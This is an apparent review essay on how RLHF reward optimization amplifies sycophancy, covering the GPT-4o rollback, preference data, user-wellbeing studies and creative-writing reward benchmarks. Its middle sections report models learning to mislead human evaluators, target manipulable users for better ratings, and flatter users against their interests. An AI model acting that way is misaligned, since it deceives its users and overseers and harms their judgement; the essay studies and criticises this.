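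But quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount still ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-N does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that training makes more common.

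Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the amount of preference data limits the possible improvement. In a simplified model where the quality of each output is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the base policy. K sets a limit because a system close to the base policy can't concentrate on the best outputs. M sets another because M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, and even the best of those is only so far above average. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the base policy adds risk without raising the achievable gain.

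Aouad and colleagues tested values of M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold scores well, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well. Either way, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. They found each peak by checking the gold score at many values of N, which a developer with a limited number of human ratings can't do.

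Collecting new ratings during training also helps, because the reward model can learn from outputs it scores too highly. According to the survey, this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. On their assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

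### A rule for any trait

These curves describe overall quality, but they don't show which traits training will make more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a rule that does. Let g(y) be any trait of an output y, such as its length, or a value of 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal trained system multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by exp(β·r(y))/Z, where Z is the average of exp(β·r) over the base policy's outputs. The average of g after training is therefore

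(base-policy average of g · exp(β·r)) / Z

Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Subtracting the original average of g therefore gives

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's outputs. A trait becomes more common if, among the outputs the system already writes, it tends to go with a high value of exp(β·r). It makes no difference whether raters cared about the trait or it merely accompanied something they liked.

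Best-of-N follows a similar rule, in which the change is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. *CriticHack* (2026) uses the same exponential formula for robots, to predict which failures training will make more common.

Sycophancy is a useful test of the rule, and a practical concern: OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over it in April 2025. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can, which is false. The base policy agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that raters choose agreement 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5·β):

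| Optimization pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

A modest preference among raters can therefore become the system's usual behaviour. But Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the base policy is confident of the facts and almost never agrees. With a starting rate of 1%, β = 4 would raise agreement about sevenfold, but only to about 7%.

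Real answers of each kind vary in score, so training doesn't always favour the kind with the higher average. Light training does, because exp(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r when β is small. With heavy training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 3. Correcting answers have a much higher average score, and training with β = 1 cuts agreement from 30% to 16%. With β = 4, agreement instead rises to 93%, nearly all of it in the charming style. A developer who tested only light training would expect agreement to fall.

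### When raters' choices reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out what bias in the ratings would make the reward favour agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one provide direct evidence. If p is the chance that a rater picks the agreeing answer in such a pair, the log-odds for that pair are log(p/(1 − p)). If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average of these log-odds equals the average score gap between the two kinds of answer, so light training increases agreement exactly when that average is positive. If the choices fit the model poorly, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on how poor the fit is.

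Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the other 10% are so bad that they each have only a 1% chance. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the bad ones, so the average across all agreeing answers is −0.09.

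This condition guarantees the direction of the change only for very light training. In the same example, training with β = 1 would raise agreement from 30% to about 37%. Training makes the terrible agreeing answers rarer but the ordinary ones, which usually score higher than a correction, more common.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the second cause should be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as Arena voters do.

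In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave earlier evidence that raters reward agreement. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or matched the user's views. They estimated how each feature affected people's choices, holding the others constant. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters rewarded truthfulness too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

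An effect of that size could still matter after training. A 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. In the simple example, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to 53% at β = 4. But real answers have other features that can offset this effect. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

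They also found sycophancy in five chatbots of the time, all trained partly on human feedback. The chatbots praised the same poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Suggesting a wrong answer to a factual question lowered one chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%. These tests examined only the finished systems, so they don't show how much of the sycophancy came from preference training.

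### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on three open reward models, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct mistakes.

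Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different language model answer the same prompts and used best-of-N to choose among its answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

A reward that favours correction on most prompts doesn't necessarily reduce agreement overall. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 0.5 points on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.5 points on the rest, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. With β = 4, agreement would rise to 76% on the first group and fall to 5% on the second. The overall rate would remain 30%, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the change.

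The 30–40% figure is a rough estimate. The instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for tone or length. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. One asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no mistake to correct. The best-of-N result is more reliable but less surprising, since choosing answers by a score that favours agreement should produce more agreement. It mainly shows that a tilt towards agreement measured on one model's answers also applies to another's.

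### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β·r) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers. In the simple muscle example λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels agreement's advantage and keeps it at 30%. The researchers prove that, of all systems that agree no more often than the base policy, this one is closest to the system that ordinary training would produce. The relative probabilities within each group of answers stay the same, so whatever else training has taught the system about writing a good correction remains. But the penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training.

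Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. This could fail to fix the problem in the 35/65 example, where average agreement barely changes. Almost no penalty would be needed, so agreement would stay near 76% on a third of the prompts.

Either version needs a detector that recognises when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it. Endorsement is easy to recognise if the answer begins "Yes, you're right", but harder if the answer only lists facts that favour the user's view. The detector is another proxy, and training against it would favour answers that agree with the user in ways it misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a system with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement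 from the reward.

### Where people prefer agreement

Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account in a study of three preference datasets. A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and scored how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit support. The researchers then compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected:

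| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often in HH-RLHF and Arena, and hardly at all in Community Alignment. The next table shows the difference between the "more" and "less" columns, in percentage points, for three kinds of claim:

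| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claim about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards agreement in preference data is concentrated in particular kinds of claim, and that much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where a chatbot should disagree.

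The study also doesn't show that the effect on a trained system would be small, because the researchers didn't train one on these preferences. Among HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreement, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the muscle example. A reward model could also overgeneralize and learn to reward agreement itself if users in its training data are usually right.

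In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model, using an AI judge in place of human ratings. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a grading rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. One rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

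After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.1 at step 250, so training gradually enlarged a bias in the rubrics. But the final gap of 3 points was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

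Some sycophancy also arises after training. Across 14 existing models, putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average.

### Wrong answers that look right

Training can also make errors harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on Arena votes and one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers. The programming model's reward depended only on whether its program passed the two easiest tests. People then judged answers and programs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

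They approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they also approved more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
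| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

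Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original paper's code. In training, the question-answering model saw extracts so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from them. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. In terms of the covariance rule, the reward could covary strongly with persuasiveness but only weakly with correctness. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately to imitate realistic human evaluation, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

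Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with a newer model, full passages and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original run. When they kept the newer model and the other changes but went back to giving the system short extracts and the reward model no passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while the newer model or another change may explain why accuracy no longer fell.

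They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues' figures still show that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models. But the figures are weak evidence about how often this happens when both the system and the reward model have the information needed to recognise a correct answer.

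## Approval in the moment and benefit over time

A reward model that predicted approval perfectly could still be the wrong target for training, because people sometimes approve of answers that don't benefit them. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and changed the model's system prompt that Sunday to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

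The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the company thinks the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

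Adding a useful signal can make flattery more common if that signal gets too much weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data favours flattery by 1 point. If the thumbs data makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.2 points. At 40%, flattery leads by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or report a test with only the thumbs signal removed, so it's unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

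OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Those users may well have liked the update, in which case the test measured approval correctly and still led to a bad decision. But they might also have liked it less after a few weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, is closer to the second explanation, attributing the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither account defines long-term satisfaction or reports measuring it. In the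 longer account, OpenAI promises more specific remedies, including tests for sycophancy and a rule that behaviour problems can block a launch even when user tests look good.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Long-term satisfaction may not be a reliable guide to benefit either. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users objected to losing the choice itself, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

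OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite a petition with more than 21,000 signatures (Small, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users objected partly because the newer model seemed cold. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of how much people valued the model, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and many people never change a default.

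The protesters were defending the version that remained after OpenAI withdrew the April update. The retirement notice doesn't describe that version as too agreeable, but Small reports that critics did, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention the model. The protest therefore shows strong approval of a model with a disputed record.

The protesters' approval also differed from a thumbs-up because many of them had used GPT-4o for a long time, compared it with its replacement and given reasons for wanting it back. Some reasons were practical, such as the work they had put into learning to use the model for creative projects. But a person can stay satisfied for months with something that is bad for them, and the posts can't show whether that happened here. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, whose owners cared enough to post.

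### What an agreeable answer does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured people's approval of agreeable answers separately from the effects of those answers. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a system affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, a system might reply to "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still flatters them.

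They first tested eleven models: four closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open ones from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. An AI judge identified the replies that explicitly affirmed or explicitly declined to affirm the user's action. The endorsement rate is the share of these replies that affirmed it.

| Messages | Number | Human endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
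|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, where the first two are gaps in percentage points and the third is the models' endorsement rate. Treating the 48 as percentage points also gives the 87% in the table, since 39% plus 48 points is 87%.

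The rates also leave out replies that took no clear position. On requests for advice, the median model took an explicit position in only 885 replies, so roughly a quarter of all its replies explicitly affirmed the user's action. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the models still looked sycophantic when they also counted implicit affirmation.

The human figures are an imperfect standard. They came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and the 2025 version acknowledges that they probably reflect American norms. The 0% for the Reddit posts results from how the researchers selected them. A friend who heard only the poster's side would surely have agreed sometimes. Meng, a critic, similarly wrote in a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), that people are also likely to be sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues replied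 that users treat one system as adviser, editor and neutral opinion at once, so no single human comparison is quite right.

The experiments on people don't depend on this comparison. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took the person's side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed the average answer, in points on a seven-point scale:

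| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, had more trust in the system that wrote them and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 version, which covers the first and third experiments, quality ratings were 9% higher for the sycophantic replies in both. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

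It is less certain whether those replies harmed people. In the imagined conflicts, the sycophantic replies moved people away from a verdict that many readers had reached. In the live chats, nobody else had judged who was right, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Part of the difference may also have arisen because the non-sycophantic chatbot made people more willing to apologise than they were before the chat. The experiments measured people's intentions straight after a single interaction, not whether they apologised or what happened to the relationship.

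An exploratory result helps explain the effect: the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. The user may not notice the omission, and the other person, who bears some of the harm, doesn't rate the answer.

Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make systems seem less empathetic. In the first experiment, a warm style didn't significantly change how much replies affected people's judgement, which suggests that a system could in principle be friendly without taking the user's side.

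### Preferences that change with use

Cheng and colleagues studied a single interaction. Repeated use may also change what people want, so their later approval may depend partly on the system they have been using. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who wanted to talk about a recent emotional experience. In two experiments, participants chose between an AI (GPT-4o in one, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the AI or the stranger for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice.

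People rated the AI above a human only if they had chosen the AI. An AI judge found no difference in how much empathy the AI showed to people who had chosen it and people who hadn't. The ratings therefore depended on what people had wanted as well as on what the AI wrote.

Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking with an AI made people more likely to choose one again. But their participant counts show that the human conversations account for most of the gap:

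| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Talking with an AI barely changed the overall share of people who preferred one, while talking with a stranger made many people more willing to talk to one again, probably because strangers were less judgemental than people had expected. Fear of judgement was one of the main reasons for choosing the AI, so some of those choices were a poor guide to what people value on reflection, because they were based on a mistaken belief, which five minutes of talking with a stranger corrected.

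The month-long study, carried out with OpenAI, provides better evidence that using AI itself changes preferences. In it, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. They could choose both.

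| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group, so daily contact with a chatbot wasn't enough to change them, and what people talked about mattered. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, but people who already liked confiding in a chatbot may have prompted more of that validation.

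The researchers adjusted for noticeable differences between the groups at the start. A larger concern is that the analysis includes fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys. People who enjoyed the conversations may have been more likely to finish. The study also relied on what people said they would do, and Shi and colleagues didn't examine whether the change left anyone better or worse off. It could help someone with few people to confide in but harm someone who stops calling a friend.

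During training, a system can also raise its approval by changing the user instead of improving its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated an early version of this in 2024. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings, and some of the models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to target those users and behave normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would have looked reassuring. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show that training can produce this behaviour if such users exist, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real systems.

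Changing someone's preferences isn't always wrong, since teachers and friends do it all the time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore proposes that developers govern how a system changes people's preferences instead of trying to satisfy their existing ones. It would accept changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good evidence and that don't involve manipulation. The condition about reflection is hard to apply when using the system has changed the person doing the reflecting. On day 1 of the month-long study, a participant might have disliked the idea of confiding in an AI, and by day 28 they might have been glad to do it. It isn't obvious which judgement should count.

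### Should preferences be the target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that people construct their preferences from their values, and that a ranking of options leaves out much of what those values mean. They proposed that instead of targeting preferences, an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, which the people it affects could agree on.

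Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no record of choices, however long, can establish what people ought to choose, because it doesn't show why they chose as they did. This is a fair objection to reading values directly from data, but it applies equally to the alternatives. A survey of life satisfaction also only records people's answers, and someone has to decide that satisfaction is what matters.

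In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training that focuses on immediate preferences and neglects later effects. They review evidence that AI use can bring quick benefits but later harm thinking, relationships, emotional life or sense of control. In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. This supports their argument that users can be satisfied with AI that is harming them. It is weaker evidence against preference-based training, because a tool that gave only correct and unflattering answers could also lead users to lose skills. Denton and colleagues also say that training methods aren't the only cause of these harms.

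In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare a good assistant to a therapist who doesn't accept everything a client says, or a mentor who criticises a bad idea. They want every provider to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being, measured by outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal.

The opposing view is that people are the best judges of their own good. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in 1859, arguing that people care most about their own welfare and know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else can. A chatbot has only what the user has typed to go on, and its developer usually knows less. The developer also has its own interests and might describe a product decision as concern for users. Some #Keep4o protesters made this complaint, and one compared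 OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

People may also value making their own decisions, even if they sometimes decide badly. If a developer trained a system to agree with Reddit's verdict on every quarrel, users from communities with different ideas about family duty would have to put up with another group's standards. Well-being scores are also proxies, so a system trained to reduce reported regret could learn to talk people out of regretting things, which would improve the score without improving their lives.

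These are strong reasons to let people choose what kind of help they get, but weaker reasons to train a model on their approval of individual replies. Someone can want an honest critic and still give a thumbs-up to praise. If the two conflict, following the thumbs-up overrides the person's broader choice. Respecting people's judgement of their own good also doesn't justify ignoring harm to others, such as the other person in a quarrel.

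Anderson and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by making the well-being mode optional. Users could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This addresses much of the concern about paternalism, but it relies on people choosing the coach when they need one. Someone sure they are right in a quarrel may see no reason to. The developer would also have to train the coach on something other than immediate approval, or it would gradually learn to stop challenging people.

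### What delayed feedback has measured

One alternative to immediate approval is to ask people again after they have acted on an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that does this. After a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the user rates the conversation on a five-point scale. If a similarly worded email on the same topic arrives later, BITE shows the conversation again and asks whether the rating should change.

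Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They lowered their trust rating in 32 cases and raised it in 8, for an average fall of 0.38 points. Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with that many measures, a result so close to the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be chance. Some of the fall may also have had nothing to do with consequences. Asking people whether they want to revise a rating invites them to find fault, and a rating near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise.

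The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. An immediate rating would have rewarded ChatGPT's answer. Another participant found that a recipe was confusing and made less food than expected. Neither could have seen the fault at first.

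Delayed ratings help when later events reveal that the advice was bad. They would probably work less well for the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, where the advice itself can keep the user from finding out. A user who doesn't apologise may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and the chatbot may have left them more certain that they were right. They could still sincerely give the advice full marks two days later.

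Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the delayed ratings, so their study doesn't show whether doing so would produce better answers. Training on later outcomes would also be difficult, because many other things affect someone's life between a conversation and a survey. If a change in a chatbot's style raised well-being by one twentieth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The month-long study with OpenAI had 981 participants. A trial of that size, split into two groups, would have the same chance only if the effect were more than three times as large. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger trial before releasing an update, and could also survey users' friends or partners. But the trial would only compare two versions of a system, while reinforcement learning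 needs a score for every answer.

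## Whether reward models recognise good creative writing

To train a system to write better stories, developers need a reward model that can distinguish good stories from dull ones. General benchmarks barely test this, so two research groups have built tests for creative writing, one from trained annotators' scores and the other from Reddit votes. They reached opposite conclusions about whether a reward model should write out its reasons.

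### Removing the obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, meant to differ only in creative quality. Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to slogans and eulogies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the drafts into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five texts per prompt. An automatic screen then discarded about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

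Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, received eight hours of training and scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 is original, stylish and good enough to publish, a 2 is competent but predictable, a 1 is formulaic, and a 0 is fundamentally flawed or off topic. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. In the typical English pair, one text scored 3 and the other scored 2.

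The screening didn't remove every other difference. In English, the lengths of the winning texts vary about three times as much as those of the losing texts, so the pairs can't all be closely matched in length. The rubric's description of a score of 1 also covers texts in the wrong language, which isn't a matter of taste. And because a two-to-one split among annotators was enough, a perceptive reader would sometimes disagree with the label.

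Ying and colleagues tested four standard reward models, three generative ones that write out their reasoning first, and 14 AI judges:

| Type of model | Average accuracy, both languages | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| AI judges | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Generative reward models | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

At least one of the standard models did better than chance, although they describe these models as statistically indistinguishable from it. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always give a result within 3 points of 50%, and RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6% in English. Some other results are too low to be guesswork. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the Chinese pairs, so it must have tended to favour qualities that they marked down.

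### The 81.8% figure

The best of the three generative reward models that Ying and colleagues tested, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, was 81.8% accurate in English, and their abstract gives this figure as the accuracy of generative reward models. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%, so the three average 67% in English. They average 62% in Chinese. RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning, did as well in English as the second-best generative model.

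The published results also contain at least one probable error. The English scores for two standard models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are identical in seven of eight genres and in the overall average, and differ only for functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%). The two models differ in size, developer and purpose, so a copying mistake is far more likely than coincidence. AceMath is also a strange choice for this test, because NVIDIA built it to score solutions to mathematics problems. Its poor performance on creative writing is weak evidence about the reward models that developers use for chatbots.

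The text and the table also differ on the best Chinese result for a generative model, which is 64.5% in the text and 73.3% in the table. Elsewhere the text reports only 62.5% for the top bilingual reward model. Some of these mismatches may be left over from the paper's first version (October 2025).

A later test casts more doubt on the headline result. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an English accuracy of 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, 22 points below the original figure. The two papers report similar accuracies for a sibling model built on DeepSeek (57.4% and 56.8%), so a general difference in method probably isn't the cause. The later paper introduces a competing reward model, which scored 63.2%, and its developers had no reason to make the older one look good. But in its experiments on another benchmark,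 swapping the order of the two answers changed RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12 points, which may explain the discrepancy. If 59.8% is right, the three generative models average about 60% in English, and most of their advantage disappears.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that reward models rely on brittle rules specific to each genre, because accuracy in single genres ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% among the standard models. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry. Nearly all the percentages for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that it had about 11 pairs and that the two models got 2 and 9 of them right. A model that guessed would get 2 or fewer, or 9 or more, right about once in 15 attempts, and the study tested 21 models. The results for fiction are better evidence because they rest on many more pairs.

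### How useful a modest accuracy is

An accuracy of 60% sounds poor, but it can still improve a system's writing. Suppose that quality and score both follow normal distributions across the texts a system writes, with a correlation of ρ between them. For two random texts, the chance that the better one has the higher score is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

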